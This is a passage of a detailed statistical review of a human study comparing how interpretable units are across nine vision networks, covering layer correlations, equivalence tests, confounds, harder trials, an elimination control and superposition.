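The researchers looked for properties that might help with that choice. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the score with exemplars and three properties. The first is a layer's position in the network, which they compared with the average score of the layer's sampled units, so a positive number means that later layers tended to score higher. The second is local contrast, which measures how sharply the activation peaks at one place in the image. The third is the share of positions in a unit's grid where its value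 is zero or below, averaged over the ImageNet validation images. An asterisk marks a reported p-value below 0.05.

| Model | Layer position | Local contrast | Share of inactive positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | −0.24* | 0.09 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.09 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.39* | 0.14 | 0.31* |
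| WideResNet-50 | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| ViT-B | 0.26 | not measured | 0.22* |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.64* | not measured | 0.11 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Later layers score clearly higher only in the two CLIP-style models (p < 0.01 for the CLIP ResNet-50 and p < 0.001 for the CLIP ViT-B). The correlation between layer position and score is much smaller in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that training on very large datasets might make later layers easier to understand and early layers harder. They reason that the average scores barely changed, so if later layers gained, early ones must have lost.

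The contrast with the ImageNet versions is less certain than the asterisks suggest. One correlation can be significant and another not, without the difference between them being significant. The usual test compares two correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$, from $n_1$ and $n_2$ layers, with

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(r_1) - \operatorname{artanh}(r_2)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1 - 3} + \frac{1}{n_2 - 3}}}$$

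and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. ViT-B has 12 blocks with two feed-forward layers each, which would make 24 layers. With 0.64 against 0.26, $z$ is about 1.6. A ResNet-50 has about 112 eligible layers, and 84 random draws would hit about 60 of them. With 0.39 against 0.16, $z$ is about 1.3.

Neither difference is significant alone, but both are in the same direction, and combining them gives about 2.1. These figures are rough because the formula is only approximate for rank correlations and the layer counts are estimates. They suggest the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

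The layer averages are also noisy in the ResNets. If 84 units fall on about 60 layers, most averages come from one or two units and have a standard error of about 7 points or more. This noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the true correlations with layer position may be stronger than the small values in the table. In GoogLeNet, some layers run in parallel, so their position is not precisely defined.

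Local contrast fails to predict how easy units are to understand. If units with a sharp peak were easier, the correlations should be positive, but five of the seven are negative, including the only significant one (−0.24 for ResNet-50). With seven tests, there is about a 30% chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 even if no real correlation existed.

Sparseness, the share of inactive positions, is slightly more closely related to the score. The researchers describe the relationship as weak and non-significant, but two of their nine p-values are below 0.05, and the one for the CLIP ResNet-50 remains significant after a correction for nine tests.

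This measure and the coarser one, the share of images in which a unit is inactive everywhere, could hide a stronger relationship because of how they define inactivity. They count values of zero or below as inactive, since many networks set negative values to zero before passing them on. But many of the sampled units in the ResNets are outputs of convolutions, and batch normalization then adds a fixed amount to each channel before the network removes the negative values. A convolution's output can be below zero almost everywhere and still be active after that shift, so the share of values below zero is a poor measure of how often these units fire.

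No statistic of the activations comes near the noise ceiling of 0.82, but the Machine Interpretability Score, which measures how similar the query images are to the reference images, reaches 0.80. This suggests that a unit's score depends mainly on how much the images that excite it look alike.

### "No practically relevant differences" and a possible regression

Zimmermann and colleagues report "no practically relevant differences" between any of the models in their introduction, but their abstract says the newest models appear less interpretable than older ones, "hinting at a regression rather than improvement". Both statements can be true. If ViT-B were 5 points below GoogLeNet, for example, that would be a regression, but one smaller than the researchers' 10-point threshold.

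The evidence that newer models are harder to understand from exemplars is that ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B scored below GoogLeNet. This order alone is weak evidence, because GoogLeNet would come first one time in three even if all three models were equally easy to understand. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* supports GoogLeNet's lead, giving it the highest automatic score of 835 models. That ranking uses all of a model's layers except the first and last, so the narrow choice of GoogLeNet layers in the human experiment probably doesn't explain its lead. However, the automatic score only estimates how well people understand the units, so any errors in that estimate carry over to the ranking.

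The experiment does not establish the abstract's stronger claim that modern models sacrifice interpretability for accuracy. Interpretability showed no dependence on accuracy when measured with exemplars. It declined as accuracy rose when measured with feature visualizations, but that comparison included no transformers, so ConvNeXt-B was the only one of the two newest designs in it.

The summary on Zimmermann and colleagues' project page states that no design choice significantly affects the interpretability of units, but the paper reports a significant effect of adversarial training with feature visualizations. The same page presents GoogLeNet as more interpretable than the eight other models. A more careful statement is that no design choice produced units that people understood better than GoogLeNet's, with either kind of reference image.

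A non-significant difference does not show that two models are equal, because noisy data can hide a real difference. Suppose ViT-B had measured 6 points below GoogLeNet. The difference would not be significant after Holm's correction, yet the 95% interval for this pair alone would run from 1.5 to 10.5 points. The data would favour a real difference, possibly one as large as the researchers' threshold.

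To show that two models are practically equal, one has to reverse the burden of proof. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least 10 points and checks whether the data rule this out. At the 5% level, the measured difference then has to be smaller than about

$$10 - 1.645 \times 2.3 \approx 6.2 \text{ points}$$

where 2.3 is the standard error of the difference. Under these assumptions, each pair of models falls into one of three groups:

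- Below about 6 points, the data support the claim that there is no practically relevant difference.
- Between about 6 and 7 points, the data show neither that the models differ nor that they are practically equal.
- Above about 7 points, the models differ significantly, and the data can't exclude a true difference of 10 points or more.

The few pairs that differ significantly with exemplars weaken the claim that no two models differ in a practically relevant way, because their true differences could be 10 points or more even if all their measured differences are smaller. The claim is well supported for pairs whose averages are close together.

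Each error bar in the published plot is a 95% interval for one model's average, so the bars do not settle which pairs of models differ significantly. The researchers computed each interval by repeatedly drawing units at random from the model's sample, with replacement, and averaging their scores. Two bars can overlap even when the difference is significant in a test of that pair alone. With the released answers, one can estimate each pair's difference directly by resampling the units of both models in the same way, recording the difference between the averages each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results. This calculation should use only the trials of standard difficulty.

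## What a comparison of released models cannot separate

Even an exact measurement of the gap between two of these models would not show what caused it. Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine existing networks rather than training their own. Most came from different groups in different years, so the networks differ in many ways at once.

Nine average scores can determine at most nine numbers, such as a baseline and eight effects. But at least nine things that might matter vary across these models: width, depth, attention, the amount of training data, the objective, adversarial perturbations, the redesigned parts of the CLIP ResNet-50, the training recipe, and the layers from which the units came. Even if each of these simply added or subtracted a fixed number of points, and people's scores contained no noise, many different sets of effects would fit the nine averages equally well. The remaining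 option is to compare models in pairs and check how much changes within each pair.

The table's middle column follows the paper's description of its contrasts. The right-hand column is an inference from the architectures and how people usually train them.

| Pair | Chosen to show the effect of | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CLIP ResNet-50 | training data | objective, parts of the architecture, recipe |
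| ViT-B, CLIP ViT-B | training data | objective, recipe |
| ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B | building block | layers sampled, size of the image grid, recipe, possibly training data |
| ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 | depth | wiring between layers, channels per layer, number of parameters |
| GoogLeNet, any newer model | size | year, recipe, wiring, layers sampled |
| ResNet-50, robust ResNet-50 | adversarial training | accuracy, possibly recipe |

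### Captions, data and a redesigned ResNet

CLIP's designers altered ResNet-50 before they trained it. They replaced its first large convolution with three small ones, averaged neighbouring values before shrinking a grid, and replaced the plain average at the end with an attention layer. That layer holds nearly all of the 12 million extra parameters. Participants did not judge its units, since only convolutions, normalization layers and block outputs were eligible, but the rest of the network was trained to produce its input.

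The two CLIP-style models may have been trained on different pictures. The paper gives LAION as the source for both, but for the ResNet-50 it also cites the original CLIP work, which used a private collection of 400 million captioned pictures. If the ResNet-50's weights came from that work, the two training sets are the same size but contain different pictures.

If the effects simply add, the measured difference between the two ResNets is

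$$d = \delta_{\text{data}} + \delta_{\text{objective}} + \delta_{\text{architecture}} + \delta_{\text{recipe}}$$

and a value of $d$ near zero constrains only the sum. The ViT-B pair removes the architecture term but keeps the other three. To separate data from objective, researchers would need two more kinds of model: one that learns category labels from hundreds of millions of pictures, and one that learns captions from about a million. They wouldn't have to train the first kind from scratch. The 835 models that Zimmermann and colleagues later scored automatically include a ResNet-50 that learned from roughly a billion Instagram pictures before its final training on ImageNet labels.

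### The transformer and its convolutional counterpart

Comparing ViT-B with ConvNeXt-B does not isolate the effect of attention versus convolution, because the units came only from feed-forward layers in ViT-B but from a wider pool in ConvNeXt-B. The two models seem well matched otherwise, since ConvNeXt uses many design choices from transformers, including wide feed-forward layers, the same type of normalization and cutting the image into patches first.

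Common implementations of ConvNeXt write its feed-forward layers as linear layers, which are mathematically the same as convolutions that act on one position at a time. If the researchers picked layers by their type in the software, they skipped these layers in ConvNeXt-B, even though these layers are the closest match to the ones tested in ViT-B. The paper doesn't settle whether this happened, but a reader could check the layer names of the tested units in IMI.

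### GoogLeNet as the only old network

GoogLeNet differs from the newer models in size, age and training recipe. Unlike them, it also has no skip connections, and it classifies only about 69% of ImageNet photographs correctly. We cannot determine from the nine-model data which of these differences matters.

The choice of GoogLeNet also creates a selection effect, which the paper does not discuss. Researchers had developed feature visualization on this network, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that people widely claim it is more interpretable than others. Comparing it with ordinary newer models is likely to make newer models look worse, even if the typical network has not changed. Testing people on a second network from 2014, the same year as GoogLeNet, would help. The VGG networks are from that year and are among the 835 models with automatic scores, but nobody has tested people on their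 units in this experiment.

### Adversarial training, the cleanest pair

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $L$ over pictures $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst nearby picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x + \delta,\, y) \right]$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the pixels and $\varepsilon$ limits its size. The two ResNet-50s share their layers, their million photographs and their labels. The researchers also drew units from the same kinds of layers in both, so none of the problems with GoogLeNet's or ViT-B's layers arise. The gain with feature visualizations is therefore the best-supported causal claim in the experiment, and the absence of a gain with exemplars is the null result with the fewest alternative explanations.

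The paper does not give the training recipes, so the two networks may also differ in the number of epochs or the learning rate. The comparison also includes only one value of $\varepsilon$. Training several ResNet-50s with the same recipe but increasing values of $\varepsilon$, starting from zero, would show whether scores rise steadily with robustness.

### One training run per model

Two networks with the same design and training recipe still learn different units, because they start from different random weights and are trained on the images in a different order. The experiment has only one trained network of each kind, so its error bars cover the uncertainty from sampling 84 units per network but not the variation between training runs.

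The effect on a comparison is easy to write down. If the standard deviation of a model's average score between runs is $\sigma_r$ points, the standard error of the difference between two kinds of model becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 15^2}{84} + 2\sigma_r^2}$$

If results did not vary between training runs ($\sigma_r = 0$), the standard error of the difference between two models would be the 2.3 points from the power analysis. With $\sigma_r = 2$ points, which is a guess, it would be 3.7 points, and the 95% interval for one pair would widen from about ±4.5 to about ±7 points. A much larger $\sigma_r$ is unlikely, because variation between runs adds to the spread of the nine averages, and that spread is narrow.

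The training recipe could matter more than the random initialization. In a ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues trained themselves, the automatic score reached about 0.93 after the first of 100 epochs and then fell, so the length of training alone can change a model's score. Their list of 835 models includes at least 18 released versions of ResNet-50, most of which differ only in recipe. Testing people on a few of these would show how much the results can vary between networks with the same architecture and training photographs. A difference between architectures should be larger than this variation to count as an effect of architecture.

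### A 13-fold range of sizes

On a logarithmic scale of parameter count, the nine models cover less than a third of the distance from GoogLeNet to the vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. In the cleanest comparison of size, WideResNet-50 has only about 2.7 times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

Zimmermann and colleagues expect that larger models would not change the picture much. A rough calculation shows how precisely the nine models can estimate a trend with size. If each model's average score has a standard error of 1.6 points and scores change linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, the estimated slope has a 95% margin of about 3 points per tenfold increase in size, whatever the scores are. Going from 89 million to 22 billion parameters is about 2.4 tenfold increases, so even if the nine models showed no trend, the true score at 22 billion could be up to about 7 points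 higher or lower than at 89 million.

The margin of about 7 points is below the researchers' threshold of 10, which supports their conclusion. But it assumes that averages deviate from the line only because of noise in the sample of units. If other differences between models raise the total scatter to about 3 points, the margin doubles to about 14 points, and the data no longer rule out a practically relevant gain.

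The scaling argument rests on superposition, which depends on the number of neurons in a layer, and parameters grow much faster than that number. The 22-billion-parameter model has layers about 8 times as wide as ViT-B's and 4 times as many of them. Since the parameters of a layer grow with the square of its width, $8^2 \times 4 = 256$ accounts for the whole difference in size. The relevant extrapolation, from a doubling of width in part of WideResNet-50 to an eightfold increase, is therefore long but not absurd. The researchers' expectation is reasonable for models a few times larger than those tested, but it is a guess for models with billions of parameters, where extrapolating in a straight line could miss a change that appears only once a layer has room for most of its features.

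### Which layers the units came from

GoogLeNet's units came only from the last layers of its inception blocks. In two of each block's parallel branches, a layer reduces the input to a small number of channels before a larger convolution. In the first block, one of these reducing layers has just 16 channels. The sample left out these layers, where people should find units hardest to understand if features share neurons because there are too few neurons.

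Similarly, the first convolution in a typical early block of ResNet-50 reduces 256 channels to 64. People judged units from these layers but not from the corresponding layers of GoogLeNet, which could raise GoogLeNet's average. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

Including normalization layers does little harm in the ResNets, where they mostly duplicate the convolutions. ConvNeXt-B's normalization layers instead rescale all the channels at a position together. This can change which photographs rank highest for a channel, and automatic scores also tend to be lower for these layers than for convolutions. If people's scores follow the same pattern, including these layers lowered ConvNeXt-B's score but not GoogLeNet's.

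The released data allow a partial test. In ResNet-50, the layers most like GoogLeNet's are the third convolution of each block, its normalization and the block's output, which make up about three in seven eligible layers and so about 36 of the 84 units. An analyst could average only those and compare them with GoogLeNet, using the accepted answers with exemplars at the standard difficulty. With 36 units on one side and 84 on the other, the standard error of the difference is

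$$15 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{36} + \frac{1}{84}} \approx 3.0 \text{ points}$$

so the test could detect a large effect of layer choice but not one of 3 or 4 points. Adding the matching units of WideResNet-50 would help a little.

*ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* has no data for the opposite test, on GoogLeNet's squeezing layers, because its participants never saw units from them. At the original pay and rate of rejected answers, testing another 84 units would cost only about $300 before Mechanical Turk's fees. GoogLeNet also comes first in the automatic ranking, which includes its middle layers, and this suggests that its lead would shrink but not disappear.

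Anyone who sorts the units by layer should look closely at the names. Two units that Zimmermann and colleagues display show why:

- One ViT-B unit with a human score carries the label of a normalization layer in the first block, although the paper states that the transformer units came only from feed-forward layers. Either the pool was slightly wider than described or the label is wrong.
- One DenseNet-201 unit is channel 1369 of a normalization layer in the 48th layer of the third block. A DenseNet layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, 32 channels from each after an initial 256, so this channel is a rescaled copy of one that the 35th layer produced.

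About a quarter of DenseNet-201's eligible layers are copying layers of this kind. They hardly affect the model's average, but they make any comparison between its early and late layers less clear.

### ImageNet photographs as probes

The researchers ranked ImageNet photographs for all nine models. Networks that learned ImageNet labels were trained on these pictures. The CLIP-style models were trained on web pictures, including logos, posters, screenshots and adverts, which are rare in ImageNet. Suppose a CLIP unit responds to maps. Its highest-ranked ImageNet photographs might show a few globes, some patterned fabric and an aerial view of a coast. A participant would find no common theme and the unit would get a low score, though nine maps would have made the theme obvious.

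*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) measured how much the choice of pictures can matter for a different kind of explanation, the concept labels that NetDissect gives to neurons. NetDissect labels each neuron with the concept whose marked region in a set of annotated pictures best overlaps the region where the neuron fires. The overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Of 123 neurons that responded strongly with both picture sets, ADE20k and Pascal, 69 received very different labels. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, seem to explain few of these differences, because only 7 of the 69 had an overlap above 0.04 with both of their concepts.

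Applying this result to the nine-model experiment is an inference. NetDissect can only choose among concepts marked in the pictures, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between the two lists of concepts. People in the two-image choice task can use any pattern they see. Still, the result gives good reason to think that a unit's top pictures in one collection can be a poor guide to its top pictures in another.

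This confound probably works against the CLIP-style models, so it could hide a real benefit of captions or of more data. It cannot be overwhelming, since people did about as well on those models as on the others. A direct test would probe both the CLIP-style and the ordinary models with both ImageNet and LAION pictures. An easier check, without participants, would run a million LAION pictures through the CLIP-style networks and count the units whose strongest response far exceeds their strongest response to any ImageNet photograph.

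### Averaging a channel over the image

Averaging a channel's activity over an image can rank weak activity everywhere above strong activity at one spot. An image with a value of 10 in 1% of positions and zero elsewhere averages 0.1, so it ranks below an image with a value of 0.2 everywhere. The exemplars for a channel that detects something small may therefore show a faint, widespread texture that also excites it slightly.

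When a unit's activation is averaged over its grid, a single peak counts for less on a larger grid. The first blocks of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B have 56 × 56 grids, so one peak makes up 1/3,136 of the average. Their last blocks have 7 × 7 grids, so one peak makes up 1/49, which is 64 times as much. GoogLeNet's inception blocks start at 28 × 28, so its sample contains no units from the finest grids. ViT-B, which uses patches 32 pixels wide, has 49 patches in every layer. Averaging therefore affects the models unequally, although it is hard to predict by how much.

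Many convolution outputs are also negative before the network sets negative values to zero. Suppose a channel has a value of 10 in 1% of positions and −1 everywhere else. Its average is −0.89, which could put the picture near the bottom of the ranking, even though the next layer receives a strong response at one spot and zeros elsewhere. If the researchers averaged the raw outputs, as their treatment of non-positive values suggests, some pictures that strongly activate a unit in one spot may have been ranked among those that activate it least.

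Changing the ranking rule takes little work. One can rank the photographs again by the highest value at any position, or by the average after removing negative values, and count how many of a unit's top 200 photographs stay the same. If few do, the human score applies to the average and is weak evidence of how well people would understand the feature the channel detects.

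## Experiments that change the task: harder trials and uninformative reference images

All the human scores for the nine models come from the easiest version of the two-image choice task, where both the query and reference images come from the extremes of a unit's ranking. Researchers have changed this setup in two ways, by taking query images from less extreme places in the ranking and by replacing the strongly exciting reference images with uninformative ones.

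### Less extreme query images

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their experiment on ResNet-50 and its CLIP-style version with the stronger query image at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations ("medium"), the 95th ("hard") or the 85th ("very hard"). They also moved the weaker query image up from the bottom of the ranking, apparently by the same amount. The reference images still came from the two extremes of the ranking.

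| Level | Percentile of the stronger query image | Approximate rank among 1.28 million photographs | Standard deviations above the mean, if activations were normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | above the 99.98th | 181 to 200 | 3.6 |
| Medium | 99th | 12,800 | 2.3 |
| Hard | 95th | 64,000 | 1.6 |
| Very hard | 85th | 192,000 | 1.0 |

The step from easy to medium moves the stronger query image from about 190th place to about 12,800th, though the researchers describe it as small. If activations followed a normal distribution, the gap between the two query images would shrink from 7.2 standard deviations to 4.7, and then to 3.3 and 2.1. For a unit that responds very strongly to a few photographs, the first step would remove even more of the gap.

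With exemplars as references, scores dropped sharply at the medium level and fell further as the task got harder. Scores for almost every unit followed this order. The averages for each level appear only in a plot, but it should be possible to calculate exact figures from the answers in *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability*.

People did even worse with feature visualizations. Their scores were already low on easy trials, so the researchers tested only one harder level, where scores fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing. This level is "medium" in the paper's text but "hard" in the plot's legend. If the legend is right, these trials were at the 95th percentile, and the task changed more than the text suggests.

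The paper's abstract does not mention the harder trials, but on the project page Zimmermann and colleagues warn that although scores of about 80% look promising, interpretability "breaks down dramatically" on harder trials.

People could be failing for two reasons, which the experiment does not separate. They may have formed an idea of the unit that fits only its extremes. For example, all nine strongly exciting references might show lizards, while a photograph at the 99th percentile shows gravel or tree bark, which excites the unit moderately because it looks a little like scales. A participant looking for lizards would then have to guess. Or the participant may have the right idea, a scaly texture, but be unable to judge which of two photographs has slightly more of it. Adding reference images from the middle of the range could help in the first case but probably not in the second.

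It matters little that only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level. If scores vary between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the pilot, exchanging 17 of the 80 units would typically shift a model's average by about

$$\frac{17}{80} \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{17}} \approx 1.1 \text{ points}$$

which is far too little to produce a sharp drop. The researchers also plotted the 63 shared units separately and found the same rapid decline.

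The larger limitation is that the harder trials covered only two networks, both versions of ResNet-50, so we don't know whether the other seven models would still have similar scores at the medium level. Harder trials could separate models that tie on easy ones if one model's units behave more consistently across their range of activations. A tie at the very hard level would mean less, because scores near 50% leave little room for models to differ.

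### Which units hold up

Within each network, a unit's score on easy trials did not strongly predict how many points it lost on harder ones. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that units people understand well on easy trials do not necessarily stay understandable on harder ones.

This is true of individual units, but easy scores may still be useful for choosing among them. If the loss is unrelated to the easy score, a unit that starts higher will also end higher on average. For example, if units lose 20 points on average, those that start at 95% end at about 75%, while those that start at 75% end near chance. Suppose the losses vary between units as much as the easy scores do. The correlation between easy and hard scores would then be

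$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{15^2 + 15^2}} \approx 0.71$$

before any noise from the small number of answers. Someone who wants units that people can predict across a wide range should therefore use easy scores as a first filter and then test the chosen units on harder trials.

Noise makes it difficult to tell how much any single unit's score fell. If each unit again received 30 answers per level, the standard error is 7.3 points for a score of 80% and 8.9 points for a score of 60%. The standard error of the difference is then about 11.5 points, so a unit that appears to lose 20 points might have lost almost nothing or more than 40. This noise must account for part of the apparent unpredictability.

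### The defence that activations have a single peak

Harder trials would be unfair if a unit's strong and moderate activations reflected different behaviour. Suppose a unit's activations formed two separate groups, a large one in the middle and a small one at the top. The reference images would come from the small group and the query images from the large one, and nobody could infer the behaviour behind the queries from the references. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this and found that activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly. They therefore expect the harder query images to reflect roughly the same behaviour as the easy ones.

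The check covers 15 randomly chosen units of GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two networks in the harder trials. A single peak is also weak evidence of a single behaviour. Two equally large, normally distributed groups with the same spread form one peak if their averages are at most two standard deviations apart. A small group can be further away without adding a second peak, for example when 1% of photographs form a group three standard deviations above the other 99%.

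That example matches the experiment quite closely, because the strongly exciting references are drawn from only about 0.014% of the photographs. A unit could respond to lizards at its highest activations and to something unrelated at the 95th percentile, and the histogram would not show it.

If that happened often, participants would have had an impossible task, but the result would still count against the method, because nine top images would leave out much of what a unit responds to. Researchers who explain units this way would be misled just as the participants were.

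### Judging a unit by its top images

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, raise a similar problem with tests of verbal descriptions. In the usual test, raters see the images that activate a neuron most and decide whether a description fits them. This measures only recall, the share of those images that the description covers. The description "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to lizards, because every top image shows an animal, even though most animals don't activate the neuron. The test also ignores weaker activations.

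They propose comparing the description with the neuron's activations on all images. If $a_i$ is the activation for image $i$ and $c_i$ is the probability that the image shows the described concept, the measure is the ordinary correlation

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

where $n$ is the number of images, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are averages and standard deviations. "Animal" would now score poorly, because $c_i$ is high for thousands of images on which $a_i$ is low.

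Finding $c_i$ for every image would cost about $600 per neuron and description. Oikarinen and colleagues cut this to $0.72 by showing raters only 90 images. They choose mostly images that excite the neuron strongly and probably show the concept, then correct for oversampling them. They use SigLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to estimate in advance which images show the concept, and combine its estimates with the raters' answers to reduce errors.

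They tested five automatic ways of describing neurons on 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from the last feed-forward layer of a ViT-B. The best method reached an average correlation of only 0.15 to 0.24, depending on the network and how they combined the ratings. Its short descriptions therefore account for roughly 2% to 6% of the variation in a neuron's activation (the square of the correlation). Raters mislabelled about 13% of images, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations, which supports the argument against relying on top images.

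These correlations measure descriptions that software wrote, not what people learn from reference images, so they are only indirect evidence about the two-image choice task. That task is also more demanding than rating a description, since participants have to apply what they learned to new photographs. But easy trials share the main weakness, because participants never have to predict anything about the middle of the range. The harder trials test this, and scores drop, as expected if top images describe a unit incompletely.

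The study also compares two architectures on a small scale. For the best method, the average correlation was higher for ResNet-50 than for the transformer (0.178 against 0.151) when only people's ratings counted, but lower (0.211 against 0.238) when SigLIP's estimates counted too. Neither difference is larger than about 1.3 standard errors. The data give no reason to think that short descriptions fit one network's neurons better than the other's.

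### Solving a trial by elimination

In the two-image choice task, a participant can also answer correctly without knowing what excites the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the least exciting reference images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. The participant can reject the query image that resembles those references and choose the other one, even if the strongly exciting images have no theme that the participant could put into words.

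To find out how often this happens, Colin and colleagues ran a control experiment on two networks from the nine-model study, ResNet-50 and ViT-B (which they call ViT-B/32, after its patch size). They changed only the reference images, replacing the strongly exciting ones with images ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000 by how strongly they excite the unit. These images should carry almost no information about what excites it. If people could succeed only by understanding what excites the unit, they would score 50%.

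They scored higher for both networks:

| Network | Participants | Trials | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1% to 62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3% to 55.9% |

If participants either know the answer or guess, a score of 60.0% means that they knew it in 20% of trials. For ViT-B/32 the figure is about 7%. The intervals treat all answers as independent, although each person gave 40 of them and many concern the same unit, so the real uncertainty is larger. But the 6.4-point gap between the two scores is about four times its standard error if answers are independent, and it would probably remain in a more careful analysis.

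Elimination is the most likely explanation, but the control does not prove it. Every version included reference images, so participants might have found clues in the query images alone. This is less likely because people without references stayed close to chance in the earlier laboratory experiment on GoogLeNet. The control might also overestimate how much people rely on elimination in ordinary trials, since participants may have studied the least exciting images more closely than usual when the other references were not useful. It might instead underestimate this, since the mid-ranked images may have misled some participants.

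It is unclear why the baseline is higher for ResNet-50. One possibility is that many of its sampled units are raw convolution outputs, which can be strongly negative. The photographs that produce such a unit's lowest activations may share as clear a theme as those that produce its highest. Comparing the control scores of units from different kinds of layer could test this.

### Correcting scores for the baseline

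Colin and colleagues argue that raw scores from different networks are not comparable, because the baselines differ. They give the scores from the nine-model study as 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, and they subtract each network's baseline:

$$83 - 60.0 = 23.0 \qquad\qquad 80 - 53.6 = 26.4$$

ViT-B/32 now comes out ahead (they round its figure to 27), so the ranking reverses.

Subtraction is not the only reasonable correction. A network with a baseline of 60% has only 40 points left to gain, while one with a baseline of 53.6% has 46.4. If $s$ is the score and $b$ the baseline, dividing the gain by the room above the baseline gives

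$$\frac{s - b}{1 - b}: \qquad \frac{0.83 - 0.60}{0.40} = 0.575 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.80 - 0.536}{0.464} \approx 0.569$$

and the two networks are practically tied.

Which correction is right depends on how the trials that people can solve by elimination overlap with those they can solve from the strongly exciting references. Let $p$ be the share of trials that people can solve from the strongly exciting references, and assume that they guess whenever neither method works. Three assumptions about the overlap give three different rankings:

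| Trials solvable by elimination are... | Formula for $p$ | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all solvable from the strongly exciting references too | $2s - 1$ | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| no more or less likely than others to be solvable from them | $(s-b)/(1-b)$ | 0.575 | 0.569 |
| never solvable from them | $2(s-b)$ | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The top row keeps the original ranking, and the bottom row has the same ranking as plain subtraction. If the overlap is the same for both networks, ViT-B/32 leads only if fewer than about 53% of the elimination trials were also solvable from the strongly exciting references.

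I expect the overlap to be fairly high, since some pairs of query images differ so obviously that either set of references would be enough. That would favour the original ranking or a tie. Units like the one in the corn example, which have a clear theme only at the low end, would favour the opposite result, but nobody has measured how common they are. The reverse of the control would settle the matter more directly. It would keep the strongly exciting references, replace the least exciting ones with mid-ranked images, and measure how well people do.

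The data also do not show that either network is ahead, whether the comparison uses raw scores, scores with the baselines subtracted, or the rescaled measure. The raw difference of 3 points is about 1.3 times its standard error of 2.3 points. Subtracting the baselines reverses the difference to 3.4 points, but it also adds the baselines' uncertainty, so the standard error is about 2.8 points. On the rescaled measure, the difference is 0.006, with a standard error of about 0.055.

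The control matters more for the claim that the nine models are about equally understandable. Baselines are available for only two of them, and those differ by 6.4 points, not much less than the 10 points that Zimmermann and colleagues consider practically relevant. Models with equal raw scores could still differ in how many trials people can solve from the strongly exciting references. If two models both score 80%, but one has a baseline of 50% and the other 60%, then under the middle assumption in the table people could solve 60% of the first model's trials from those references and only 50% of the second's. A difference in raw scores could also come from the baselines alone.

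### Whether knowing what a unit ignores counts

One can argue that elimination is a legitimate strategy. A person who has learned that corn leaves a unit inactive has learned something true about the unit, and can use that knowledge to predict which of two photographs will excite it more. The interpretability score measures this ability. On this view, the 60% baseline is part of what people understand about ResNet-50's units, and subtracting it discards real knowledge. The argument is especially strong for units that can take large negative values, because later layers may use those values too.

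However, this knowledge is of little use outside the task. Elimination works because one of the two query images always comes from the very bottom of the ranking, as do the least exciting references. Most photographs do not resemble those references, and knowing that a unit ignores corn does not help anyone predict whether it responds more to a bicycle or a church. Understanding what a unit contributes to the network's decisions usually requires knowing what makes it fire.

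So the raw score is a fair measure of whether people can tell a unit's extremes apart, but a misleading measure of whether they know what the unit detects. Colin and colleagues care about the second question, and for their main comparison of six vision transformers they replaced the choice between two images with tasks that offer no wrong image to reject.

In the harder trials, the weaker query image comes from higher in the ranking and looks less like the least exciting references, so elimination should work less often. This may explain some of the drop in scores. For ResNet-50, losing elimination completely would lower the score by at most 10 points, and by only about 4 under the middle assumption in the table. Running the control with query images from the 99th percentile would show how much elimination still helps at that level.

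## Experiments that change the unit: neurons compared with learned directions

In both the harder trials and the elimination control, participants still judged one channel or one neuron at a time. This complicates comparisons of whole models, because superposition may mix features more in one network than in another. A neuron's score then depends on both how recognizable its features are and how many of them share the neuron, so two networks can have the same average score for different reasons.

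### Two features on one neuron

Suppose a layer has three neurons and represents two features, feathers and wheels. Feathers lie along the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and wheels along (0.8, 0, 0.6). A photograph of a parrot, with feathers at strength 10, produces the activations (8, 6, 0), and a photograph of a truck, with wheels at strength 10, produces (8, 0, 6). The first neuron has the value 8 for both, so its nine strongly exciting reference images would be a mixture of parrots and trucks. Some participants would notice both themes, but others would look for something that parrots and trucks have in common and not find it.

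The layer as a whole still distinguishes the two features. Projecting the activations onto the feather direction gives 10 for the parrot and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 for the truck. Ranking photographs by this projection puts those with strong feathers first, so all nine reference images show feathers.

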